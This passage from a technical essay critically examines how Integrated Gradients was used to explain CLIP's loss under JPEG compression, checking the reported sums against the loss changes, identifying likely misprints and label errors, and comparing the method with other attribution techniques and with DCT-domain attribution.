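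The line from the original to the compressed copy also passes through more ordinary pictures than a line from black does. Its midpoint is an even blend of the two images, which still looks like the photograph. A line from black passes through very dark versions of the picture, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models. Gradients measured near such an image may have little to do with how CLIP handles photographs.

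An earlier paper, *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), also compared each image with a degraded version of itself. Its baseline was a heavily simplified, low-rank version of the image, and its path restored the detail step by step.

The original image also has a drawback as a baseline. Because each share contains the factor x1_i − x0_i, pixels that compression alters strongly tend to get large shares. JPEG alters textures and edges more than smooth areas. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the same problem with blurred baselines, which favor high-frequency detail because blurring changes it most. A large share at an edge may therefore be due more to how much JPEG changed the edge than to any special sensitivity of CLIP to edges.

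The loss can rise because the score of the true class falls or because the score of a wrong class rises, and a pixel's share doesn't distinguish between the two. Integrated Gradients is linear, so a pixel's share for a sum of functions is the sum of its shares for each function. One could therefore compute shares for each class score separately, but Chen and colleagues report only the shares for the loss.

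### Approximating the integral in 50 steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, because no formula gives the integral for a network as large as CLIP. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate it to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the shares add up to the actual change in output and using more points if they don't. Chen and colleagues used 50 points.

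The formula in their paper takes the gradient at the end of each of 50 steps, at α = 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1. They call this a trapezoidal approximation, but the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at both ends of each step. For the function f = xy, the gradient for x equals α along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the exact share for x is ½, and the same is true for y. The paper's 50-step sum gives 0.51 for each, for a total of 1.02 instead of 1, while the trapezoidal rule gives exactly ½ for each.

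A sum of this kind generally differs from the true total by roughly the difference between the slopes of F at the two ends of the line, divided by twice the number of steps. With 50 steps, the error is about a hundredth of that difference, so it is small when the loss rises steadily and larger when the loss rises steeply at one end and levels off at the other.

### Checking the reported sums

Chen and colleagues print the probability of the true class for each version of a picture and, under "IG", the sum of all shares. Completeness means that this sum should equal the change in loss, which can be calculated from the probabilities. For a truck from CIFAR-10, ResNet50's probability of "truck" drops from 0.0900 to 0.0401 at quality 75. The loss therefore rises by ln(0.0900/0.0401) = 0.808, and the reported sum is 0.811. Rounding in the printed probabilities could account for most of the difference.

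The table below shows the same comparison for all three qualities and for a picture of a ship on which compression lowers the loss. ResNet50 gives the original ship picture a probability of 0.0925.

| Picture (ResNet50) | JPEG quality | Probability of true class | Change in loss | Reported sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 75 | 0.0401 | +0.808 | +0.811 |
| Truck | 50 | 0.0371 | +0.886 | +0.859 |
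| Truck | 25 | 0.0300 | +1.099 | +1.055 |
| Ship | 75 | 0.1322 | −0.357 | −0.354 |
| Ship | 50 | 0.1549 | −0.516 | −0.528 |
| Ship | 25 | 0.2499 | −0.994 | −0.996 |

All six sums are within 5% of the change in loss. The largest gap, 0.044 for the truck at quality 25, is too large to be rounding error. Sampling the ends of the steps could explain the whole gap only if the loss rises much more steeply near the original image than near the compressed one. Chen and colleagues don't report the slopes, so this explanation is a guess.

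One row of the results fails the check badly as printed. It lists a probability of 0.0935 for ViT-B/32 on the original image of a truck. Compression at quality 75 would then have raised the probability to 0.7420 and lowered the loss by 2.07, but the reported sum is positive. The numbers fit if the original probability was 0.9035 and its first two decimals were swapped.

| JPEG quality | Probability of "truck" | Reported sum of shares | Change in loss from 0.0935 | Change in loss from 0.9035 |
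|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.7420 | +0.194 | −2.071 | +0.197 |
| 50 | 0.3092 | +1.068 | −1.196 | +1.072 |
| 25 | 0.0639 | +2.647 | +0.381 | +2.649 |

The same row contains separate evidence for a misprint. It lists "truck" as CLIP's label for the original image, so "truck" must have had the highest probability of the ten classes. The highest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 0.1, so 0.0935 can't be correct.

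With that number corrected, the check can cover all twelve CIFAR-10 pictures in Chen and colleagues' paper and appendix, which give 36 sums per encoder to compare with the change in loss. The average gap is 0.013 for ResNet50 and 0.004 for ViT-B/32, and the largest gaps are 0.044 and 0.016. Gaps this size matter only when compression barely changes the loss. For example, ResNet50's loss on a picture of a horse falls by 0.008 at quality 75, but the reported sum is −0.020.

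In a worse case from the STL-10 examples, ResNet50's probability for a dog falls from 0.2313 to 0.1284 at quality 50. This raises the loss by 0.589, but the reported pixel attributions add up to only 0.463, so about a fifth of the change is missing. Either 50 steps were too few for this picture or one of the numbers is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues' advice implies that this calculation needed more steps.

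The close match between sums and losses supports only the conclusion that the numerical integration was mostly accurate, though Chen and colleagues conclude from it that Integrated Gradients "serves as a good attribute for CLIP". The match doesn't test the shares given to individual pixels, because the equal split described earlier would match perfectly. Those shares are the only information the method adds, since the total can be found by running CLIP on the two images and subtracting the losses.

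### The same total, different shares

Integrated Gradients uses a straight line from the baseline to the input, but many other paths connect the two. The choice of path affects each pixel's share of the change in loss. It doesn't affect the total, as Chen and colleagues correctly observe, and they leave the path out of their notation for this reason.

The function f = xy is an example with two features. It rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and its partial derivatives are y with respect to x and x with respect to y.

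| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x | Share of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| x changes first, then y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y changes first, then x | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When x changes first, y is still 0, so the product stays at 0 and x gets no credit. When y then rises from 0 to 1, x is already 1, so the product rises by the full amount and y gets all the credit. If y changes first, x gets all the credit. Neither feature can raise the product without the other, so the three paths are different conventions for dividing their joint effect.

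An image encoder combines pixels in complicated ways. When two neighboring JPEG blocks both shift in brightness, they may create a visible edge only where their shades differ. Both blocks together cause the loss from that edge, and how it is divided between them depends on the integration path.

Chen and colleagues may have confused two kinds of independence. They attribute the method's properties to the fact that path integrals don't depend on the "parameterisation", which is the speed of travel along a given path. Changing the speed doesn't affect any pixel's share of the change in loss, but taking a different path can, even though the total stays the same.

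Integrated Gradients could also follow a path through the paper's other compressed images, from the original to the copy at quality 75, then to quality 50, and then to quality 25. For ResNet50 on the truck image, the loss rises by 0.808, 0.078 and 0.212 on these three segments, which adds up to the same 1.1 as on the straight path from the original to quality 25. Each pixel's share of the increase would generally differ, because the gradients would come from different images.

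This detour could give a share to a pixel whose value is the same at both ends. Suppose a color value is 100 in the original, 110 at quality 75 and 100 again at quality 25. On the direct line, its share is zero. On the detour, it rises by 10 and then falls by 10, and the two contributions don't cancel if the loss responds more strongly to it on the way up than on the way down. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that every path satisfies completeness, but that sensitivity follows from completeness only if no feature reverses direction along the path.

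Experiments confirm that the choice of path changes the attribution map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same baseline and input but replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the network's gradients. At each step, the method moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, toward their final values. The shares still add up to the change in output. For a photograph of a house finch, the straight path scattered many shares across the background, while the adaptive path put fewer there.

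Two arguments for the straight line are that it is the simplest path and that it treats symmetric features equally. If swapping two features never changes F, and their values are equal to each other in both the baseline and the input, they get equal shares. Of the three paths in the xy example, only the straight line gives equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no other single path treats symmetric features equally for every function.

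Averages over several paths can also have this property, but they divide the change differently from the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x, y), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x is always the smaller number, so it gets the whole change. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives ½ to each. They concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

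"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also argues that path methods are the only ones to satisfy a longer list of desirable properties, citing a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false as stated. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone's demand rises, but a network's output can rise or fall as a pixel gets brighter. They restored the result by adding a condition that forbids negative shares when the function can only rise between baseline and input. Even the corrected theorem allows averages over many paths, so it doesn't single out the straight line.

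*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that researchers publish the assumptions behind an attribution along with the map. The important assumptions in this study are that the baseline is the original image, the function is the loss on the true class, and the path is a straight line through pixel values. A statement such as "this wheel accounts for 0.2 of the rise in loss" holds only under these three assumptions.

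### Conflicting signs in the paper

In Chen and colleagues' general definition, the shares sum to the compressed image's loss minus the original's. Their tables follow this definition, since the sums are positive where the loss rises. But the paper's fourth equation, which gives the 50-step approximation, multiplies the gradients by x0_i − x1_i instead of x1_i − x0_i, which would reverse the sign of every share.

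The same equation divides by a number m that the paper doesn't define. Sundararajan and colleagues use m for the number of steps, which Chen and colleagues call N, so m is probably left over from the earlier formula and should equal N, which is 50. The equation also gives how far pixel i has moved at each step but not where the other pixels are. All the pixels must move together for the path to be a straight line.

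The color legend for the maps has the same reversed sign as the equation. Chen and colleagues draw negative shares in red and positive shares in green, and say that red marks places where lower quality increases the loss. In their tables, however, a negative share means that the loss decreases. The legend is correct if they drew the maps using the printed equation, but the meanings of red and green are swapped if they used the values behind the tables.

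The underlying shares could show which color marks an increase in loss. For the ViT-B/32 truck at quality 25, the loss rises by about 2.65, so the shares that raise it must outweigh those that lower it by that amount. The color with the greater total strength in that map must therefore mark an increase. The published maps are hard to use for this test because Chen and colleagues cut off shares beyond −1 and 1 and blended the colors with the photograph.

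## What the attribution maps show, and how far to trust them

Chen and colleagues mapped the pixels' shares for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32. The colored areas typically cluster in a few parts of the picture for ResNet50, but spread over the whole picture in a grid for ViT-B/32. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design before any training. Here, those would be the ResNet's use of local filters and the ViT's exchange of information between distant patches in its early layers.

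Chen and colleagues judged these patterns by eye and did not measure how concentrated the shares are. The strength of the colors is also hard to interpret. Each map adds 1.5 times the shares to a dimmed copy of the picture. For ViT-B/32's truck at quality 25, the shares add up to 2.65 over 50,176 pixels, an average of 0.00005 per pixel, which would change the picture's brightness by a small fraction of one gray level. They don't mention rescaling the shares. Without rescaling, a visible grid would require large positive and negative shares that almost cancel. For instance, if 5,000 pixels had shares of either 0.02 or −0.02, the magnitudes would add up to 100, and the change in loss would be the small amount left after the positive and negative shares cancel.

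### The pictures behind the maps

The main text shows two pictures per encoder, a truck and a ship. The appendix adds 40 examples, ten for each combination of encoder and dataset. The true classes come in the same order for both encoders, so Chen and colleagues probably ran the same 20 pictures through each. At quality 25, compression raised the loss in 28 of the 40 examples and lowered it in 12.

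| Appendix examples | Loss rises at quality 25 | Loss falls at quality 25 | Originals labeled correctly | Accuracy on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 3 | 3 of 10 | 71% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 88% |
| ResNet50, STL-10 | 6 | 4 | 4 of 10 | 95% |
| ViT-B/32, STL-10 | 6 | 4 | 5 of 10 | 97% |

The last two columns show that these pictures are not typical. If ViT-B/32 is right on 88% of CIFAR-10 images, it would get four or fewer right in a random sample of ten only about once in 3,000 samples. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the pictures. They may have preferred ones that CLIP gets wrong, or prepared them differently for this experiment than for the accuracy test.

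Several STL-10 examples also seem to be mislabelled. At every quality, both encoders classify the picture labelled "bird" as a car and the two labelled "car" as birds. For the original images, both give the listed label a probability below 0.5%. CIFAR-10's class list has automobile second and bird third, while STL-10's has bird second and car third. The errors would make sense if someone numbered the pictures in CIFAR-10's order but took the names from STL-10's list. The same mistake would label a frog "horse" and a horse "monkey", and the only other pictures that both encoders get wrong are labelled "horse" and "monkey".

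If this explanation is right, the loss in ten of the 40 examples was computed for a class that isn't in the picture. The loss falls in six of those ten, but in only six of the other 30. Compression would then have raised the loss in 24 of the 30 usable examples, or 80%, rather than the 70% found across all 40. The accuracy scores for STL-10 can't contain the same error, because they would then be far below 95%.

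The direction of the change also depends on the quality setting. In nine of the 40 examples, the reported sum is positive at one quality and negative at another. For example, ResNet50's loss on one CIFAR-10 airplane image rises by about 0.35 at quality 50 but falls slightly at quality 25. A map made at one setting therefore does not reliably show how compression affects the same image at another.

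### A location is not a reason

Running CLIP on the original and compressed images gives the total change in loss. An attribution map adds only the location of the pixels that contribute to that change, not what about those pixels affected the encoder. If a truck's wheel gets a large positive share, compression may have erased the spokes, drawn a false edge through the tire, or spread color into it from the bodywork. Each of these could produce the same bright patch on the map.

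An experiment with a different network, ProtoPNet, shows that a plausible location can be misleading. ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing its patches with stored examples, and it can display the matching pairs as its explanation. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) trained ProtoPNets after compressing the images of 100 randomly chosen bird classes, half of the total, at JPEG quality 20. On test images from those classes, the similarity between a patch and its stored example was significantly lower for the uncompressed version than for the compressed one, though the two look alike to a person. A user who saw the matching patches would have attributed the match to the bird's appearance, but much of the similarity came from compression artifacts.

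### Three possible sources of the grid

The grid in ViT-B/32's maps could come from the encoder's patches, JPEG's blocks or noise in the gradients. Patches and blocks would produce lines at different spacings, so measuring the grid could help tell those two apart. The table gives each spacing in pixels after enlargement to 224×224, assuming the images were compressed first.

| Structure | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
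|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 patches | 32 | 32 |
| JPEG brightness blocks | 56 | 18.7 |
| JPEG color blocks | 112 | 37.3 |
| Pixels of the small original | 7 | 2.3 |

On both datasets, the patch boundaries line up with the brightness block boundaries only at the edge of the picture. Chen and colleagues don't report the spacing of the grid they saw.

JPEG blocks alone are unlikely to explain the grid, because ResNet50's maps show no grid for the same kind of compressed pictures with the same blocks.

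The ViT's design, on the other hand, would produce a grid almost regardless of what the network had learned. ViT-B/32 turns each patch, which has 3,072 color values, into a vector of 768 numbers by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. It uses the same matrix for every patch. By the chain rule, the gradient for the color values of a patch is

Wᵀg,

where g is the gradient for the patch's 768 numbers. Inside every patch, the gradient is thus a mixture of the same 768 patterns, and nothing makes it continue smoothly into the next patch. Even if g were pure noise, the gradients would show a repeating texture with breaks every 32 pixels. A grid of that spacing would therefore be no evidence that compression damages the picture at patch boundaries, or that the ViT spreads its attention over the whole image.

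Shifting the JPEG blocks would distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could pad the top and left of a CIFAR-10 picture with four mirrored pixels, compress it, and then crop the padding off. This moves the block boundaries by 28 pixels in the enlarged picture without moving the patches. Lines that move with the blocks come from JPEG, and lines that stay come from the encoder. Repeating the test with ViT-B/16 should halve the spacing of any lines caused by patches.

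To check for gradient noise, the researcher could replace the changes made by JPEG with random changes of the same size at each pixel. If the grid looks the same, it isn't specific to JPEG compression. A ViT with random weights would show how much of the grid comes from the architecture alone.

### Four other ways to map CLIP's predictions

Researchers have applied many other attribution methods to CLIP. These methods usually explain why one image matches one text, so they attribute the similarity score rather than a change in loss.

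**Grad-CAM** uses the feature maps of an intermediate layer, each of which records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to each map, averages that gradient over all positions, and then adds up the maps, weighting each by its average. Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks by design, and *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares nine methods, describes Grad-CAM's maps for CLIP's ViTs as often noisy and imprecise.

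**Grad-ECLIP** (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a gradient method designed for CLIP. It splits the similarity score into contributions from the features of individual patches, weighting each feature channel by its gradient and each position by its importance. A ViT's attention weights govern how much each patch contributes to the image's embedding, but in CLIP they are close to zero almost everywhere, so Grad-ECLIP uses a less sparse weighting.

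**Cluster-based Concept Importance**, or CCI, hides parts of the image and measures the effect. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, group the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, which often correspond to an object or a piece of background. They then stop the encoder from attending to one cluster at a time and record how far the similarity drops. If the similarity is s for the full image and s_k without cluster k, the weight of that cluster is

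w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ (s − s_j),

where the sum runs over all clusters. The main paper describes blocking attention in every layer, but the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* mentions only the last transformer block. The two procedures are not equivalent, because information from a cluster can spread to other patches in earlier layers.

**Token CLIP** compares each image patch with each word directly, without using gradients or hiding parts of the input. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, apply CLIP's final projection, which normally produces the embeddings of the whole image and the whole text, to each patch and word separately. Each value on the map is the cosine similarity between a word and a patch, averaged over 25 slightly shifted copies of the image, with low values suppressed. The map shows which patches resemble the word, but a patch can resemble "truck" without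 having influenced CLIP's choice of label.

None of these methods directly explains the effect of compression. Subtracting the compressed copy's map from the original's gives differences that don't generally add up to the change in loss, unlike the shares from Integrated Gradients.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

Deletion and insertion are the standard tests of whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by importance. For deletion, they replaced the most important 0.5% with random noise, then the next 0.5%, continuing for 100 steps until they had replaced half the image. For insertion, they revealed pixels on a blank canvas in the same order. They measured CLIP's accuracy at each step and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. A faithful map should give a low deletion score, because accuracy falls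 early, and a high insertion score.

These are their scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with the true class name as the text:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

Khan and Lee report neither score for Token CLIP and measured localization instead. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the highest point of Token CLIP's map lay inside the object in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier method they tested. This makes the maps useful for finding objects but is weak evidence that they are faithful. If CLIP recognizes a water bird by the water, as Agarwal and colleagues found in one example, a faithful map should highlight the water and would fail the localization test. The survey in the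 supplement, where 41 people preferred CCI's maps in 91.2% of comparisons, is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because they could judge whether a map looked sensible but not whether CLIP had used the highlighted region.

Integrated Gradients isn't in this comparison. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2024) tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an EfficientNet, an ordinary convolutional classifier. By the difference between insertion and deletion scores, it ranked pixels no better than chance. Both scores were 0.113, and a random ranking would also be expected to give a difference of zero, because an image with a random 30% of its pixels revealed looks just like one with a random 70% deleted.

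This result may not be a fair verdict on the method, because the scores depend partly on whether a map highlights scattered pixels or connected areas. In the same test, Grad-CAM scored 0.303 on deletion, much worse than Integrated Gradients, and 0.364 on insertion, much better. Integrated Gradients tends to pick scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM picks large connected areas. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly ruins a photograph, but revealing scattered pixels on a black canvas takes a long time to produce a recognizable picture. The scores also depend on how a network reacts to black pixels or random noise, which are rare in photographs.

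Chen and colleagues' choice of baseline allows a more natural test than blacking out pixels. A researcher could start with the compressed copy and restore the original pixel values, beginning with the pixels that have the largest positive shares. If the map is right, the loss should fall faster than when the pixels are restored in random order. A stricter comparison would restore the pixels in order of how much JPEG changed them. If the loss fell no faster with the map's order than with that one, the gradients would have added nothing to a simple picture of the compression error. Chen and colleagues ran no test of this kind.

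The result would need a margin of error as well as an average. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) evaluates heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images. It reports each map's advantage over a control on the same image, with an interval estimated by resampling. The same procedure would suit the restoration test.

### Stability under small changes to the image

An attribution map is hard to use if it changes completely when the image barely changes. Calixto tested for this with CLIP's ViT-B/16 on 5,285 photographs. He altered each photograph by 4, 8, 16 or 32 gray levels per color value, in the direction that raises its similarity to the text so that CLIP's prediction should stay the same, and compared the maps before and after.

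Grad-ECLIP ranked pixels the most consistently. Its rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.655 for the smallest alteration (four gray levels) and 0.615 for the largest, so most of the disagreement was already present at the smallest. For RISE, which hides random parts of the image, the correlation stayed below 0.01.

The highest-ranked pixels changed even more. Calixto compared the top 100 in each pair of maps, and the largest average overlap for any method was 18.6%. If the maps have 224×224 pixels, two random selections of 100 would overlap by about 0.2%, which is the same as RISE's overlap. The best methods do far better than chance, but about four in five of their top pixels are different after a small change to the picture. RISE also draws new random masks for each run, so some of its instability might appear even if the picture didn't change.

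A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. Maps of raw attention weights kept their visual structure best (structural similarity of 0.877, where 1 means identical), but Calixto warns that they may change little because they hardly respond to the picture's content. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, raw attention weights had one of the worst deletion scores.

These results only partly carry over to Chen and colleagues' maps, because Calixto used neither Integrated Gradients nor JPEG. There is little evidence on JPEG itself. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* measures stability under compression at quality 70, but on only ten images. *Explainers in the Wild* (2021) compared explanations of ImageNet photographs before and after 15 kinds of damage, including JPEG. Each explanation came from a simple model fitted to imitate the network on inputs close to one image. The study used only pairs for which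 the network's two most probable classes stayed the same, so both explanations concern the same classes. This filter excludes images whose label changes under compression, which matter most for CLIP's lost accuracy.

A fairer stability test for maps of compression's effect would compare nearby quality settings. The maps for qualities 50 and 48 should be nearly alike if they reflect a stable property of the image. They may still legitimately differ, because a small change in the quantization table can change which step a coefficient rounds to.

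### Two general objections

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned, as an explanation of the network should. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave similar-looking maps for trained and random networks, which suggested that these maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture.

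Sundararajan and Taly, two of its inventors, replied in a note the same year. They traced the similarity to how Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the shares and included pixels that matched the black baseline, whose share is zero for any network. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network.

The reply only partly supports Chen and colleagues' maps. The maps do show whether each pixel's share is positive or negative, but each share still includes, as a factor, the amount by which JPEG changed the pixel. That amount is the same for a trained network and a random one, so the two networks' maps would tend to highlight the same edges and textures. Repeating the randomization test with CLIP would show how much of the pattern remains once this common factor is removed.

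The other objection is mathematical and applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, the shares from such a method can be no better than guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes in a feature.

For example, suppose the loss depends on a single color value, and compression raises that value from 100 to 110 and the loss by 0.2. Completeness then requires the value's share to be 0.2, however the loss changes between 100 and 110. If the loss rose steadily, moving the value back to 105 would lower it. If the loss instead peaked at 105, at 1.0 above its starting level, moving the value back to 105 would raise it.

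The theorem is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues' question than it may seem. They wanted to divide the difference between two given images, and completeness guarantees that the parts add up to the whole difference. The theorem does matter when a map is then used to predict which repair would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating such a question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs.

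For a CIFAR-10 picture, restoring the original pixels in one of the 16 brightness blocks at a time takes 16 runs of the encoder, fewer than the 50 gradient calculations behind each map. This test directly measures how much restoring each block changes the loss. To find blocks that matter only in combination, a researcher could test all 65,536 combinations of restored and unrestored blocks, at least for a few pictures.

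### Attribution by frequency

Pixel shares also use the wrong units, because JPEG rounds DCT coefficients (the strengths of the 64 wave patterns in each block) rather than pixels. Integrated Gradients can assign shares to these coefficients instead. The DCT is linear, so a straight line between two images in pixel values is also a straight line in coefficients, and the method passes through the same images either way.

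Let Δx be the change in the pixels of a block and g their average gradient along the line. The pixel shares in the block add up to the dot product Δx · g. If T is the matrix of the DCT, the change in the coefficients is TΔx, and the chain rule gives Tg as their average gradient. The share of each coefficient is its change multiplied by its average gradient, and these shares add up to

(TΔx) · (Tg) = Δx · g.

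The equality holds because JPEG's DCT preserves dot products, so the total stays the same for each block as well as for the whole picture.

A block of two pixels shows the difference. Suppose compression changes the pixel values from 100 and 110 to 105 and 105, and the average gradients of the loss are 0.02 for the left pixel and −0.01 for the right. The DCT of two values consists of their sum and their difference, each divided by √2.

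| Feature | Change | Average gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | +5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Right pixel | −5 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the pixels ÷ √2 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0 |
| Left minus right ÷ √2 | +7.07 | 0.0212 | 0.15 |

In the pixel map, the left pixel accounts for twice as much of the harm as the right one. The frequency map attributes the whole increase of 0.15 to the lost contrast between the two pixels, which is closer to what JPEG did.

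For CLIP, the calculation needs one more step because the blocks belong to the small picture, while the encoder takes an enlarged version. Software would have to treat the conversion from brightness and color values to red, green and blue, and the enlargement to 224×224, as the network's first layers. Both operations are linear apart from rounding and clipping. *DCT-domain Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Multiple JPEG Compression Classification* (2017) notes that JPEG decoding also ends with rounding and truncation, which aren't linear. Taking the DCT of the decoded copy avoids this problem because those steps have already happened.

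Summing each frequency's share over all blocks would give an 8×8 table to compare with JPEG's quantization table. It would show whether CLIP's loss rises mainly because of errors in fine texture or in gradual shading, and separate tables for brightness and color would show which matters more. One could also compare the coefficients that JPEG set to zero with those it only changed, but this would need care because zeroing a coefficient can both remove a detail and create a false edge at the block's border.

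*Feature Distillation* (2018) also examines which frequencies matter to neural networks. It writes each pixel as a sum of the 64 DCT patterns, but ranks the frequencies by the statistics of their coefficients in undamaged images. It then rounds the coefficients of the most important frequencies less coarsely to protect accuracy.

A method based on wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several sizes and positions, is closer to the calculation above. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution to the Wavelet Domain* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) proposes using wavelets to check whether a model relies on features that survive image corruption. Kasmi and colleagues later computed Integrated Gradients for wavelet coefficients by passing the gradient through the inverse wavelet transform, and proved that the shares still add up to the change in output.

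Their proof excludes Haar wavelets, which have abrupt jumps, on the grounds that the transform must be smooth. This restriction seems unnecessary. The inverse transform adds up fixed patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient, so its output changes smoothly with the coefficients even when the patterns have jumps.

On the EfficientNet test, the wavelet version scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion, while the pixel version scored 0.113 for both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kasmi and colleagues inserted and deleted wavelet coefficients for the first version and pixels for the second. A few large-scale coefficients can produce a blurry but recognizable picture, which a few pixels can't.

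Kasmi and colleagues averaged the importance of each scale over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. If CLIP also relies heavily on fine scales, JPEG would remove information it uses.

Their randomization test shows that such a finding needs a control. As they randomized more layers of a ResNet-18, the wavelet maps from Integrated Gradients became less like the original ones, but the correlation dropped less than it did for a related method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Their explanation is that even random networks tend to give more weight to coarse scales. A frequency table for CLIP would therefore show something about what CLIP has learned only if it differed from the table for an untrained encoder.

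DCT shares would fit JPEG better than wavelet shares in one respect, because each belongs to a number that JPEG rounded. They would describe the false edges between blocks less well. Where two smooth blocks meet at a false edge, the DCT would assign the harm to the blocks' average brightness, while wavelets that extend across the border would register it as an edge. No published study appears to have used either kind of share to explain how JPEG changes CLIP's loss.

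## Lost information or unfamiliar artifacts

An attribution map shows which pixels are behind a rise in CLIP's loss, but not whether a better-trained encoder would have avoided the rise. Compression may have destroyed the details that distinguish a truck from a car, so that no encoder could label the picture reliably. Or the truck may still be recognizable, and CLIP's encoder fails because it never learned to handle block edges, ringing and smeared color.

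*DeepN-JPEG* (2018), which proposes a version of JPEG for neural networks, is an early example of the lost-information explanation, in which a network can easily misclassify a strongly compressed image if the original had important features at high frequencies. Lost information and unfamiliar artifacts can both lower accuracy on the same set of images. Retraining helps to estimate how much each contributes, because a model can learn to handle artifacts but can't recover detail that the file no longer contains.

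### A formula for the two gaps

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, put this reasoning into a formula. Let X be the original images, X̂ the compressed copies, θ the weights of the trained model, and L its score on a benchmark. Here a higher L is better, unlike the cross-entropy loss. Let θ* be the weights that would give the highest possible score on the compressed copies. Then

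L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ) = [L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ*)] + [L(X̂, θ*) − L(X̂, θ)].

The left side is the total drop in the score. The first bracket is the information gap, which remains even after the best possible retraining, and the second is the generalization gap, which that retraining closes. If a model scores 90 on the originals, 60 on the compressed copies and 80 on those copies after ideal retraining, the information gap is 10 points and the generalization gap is 20.

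The equation is true by definition, since L(X̂, θ*) cancels out. That term is hard to measure because nobody can find the best possible weights, θ*. Researchers instead fine-tune the model (continue its training) on compressed images and use the score it then reaches. Better training might have raised that score further, so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the true generalization gap may be larger than the measured one, and the true information gap smaller.

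### Recognition models recover most of the drop

Three years earlier, Janeiro and colleagues had used the same reasoning without the formula. They tested each recognition model on original and compressed images, then fine-tuned it on compressed training images and tested it on the compressed images again. The tasks were ImageNet classification, object detection, and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They fine-tuned a separate model for each compression level, so each model had to adapt to only one kind of damage. They compressed all classes the same way, so a model could not infer the label from the compression strength.

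At 0.1 bits per pixel, the strongest compression they tried, they report these scores:

| Task and codec | Originals | Compressed | Compressed, after fine-tuning | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy), BPG | 81 | 59.5 | 73 | 63% |
| Segmentation (mean overlap with the true regions), a neural codec | 44.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 82% |

For neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress images, fine-tuning the object detector reduced its drop in score from at least 10 points to under 5. With one of these codecs, at 0.4 bits per pixel, the fine-tuned detector came within half a point of its score on the original images.

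Extra training can improve a model even if it has nothing to do with compression. In the example above, suppose the same amount of training on original images would have raised the score on those images from 90 to 94. Compression would then lower the score by 14 points even after retraining, although the formula gives an information gap of 10. To account for this, Janeiro and colleagues also fine-tuned the baseline models on the originals for equally long and kept whichever version of each scored better. Of the baseline models, only the detector improved with the extra training.

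Their codecs were BPG, WebP and two neural ones, so the percentages don't apply directly to JPEG. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) tested JPEG and found that medium quality settings harm segmentation more than classification. It infers that compression mostly preserves global information but causes errors in local detail. The segmentation result of Janeiro and colleagues is a reason to treat this inference with caution, because a score can fall sharply under compression and still mostly recover after fine-tuning.

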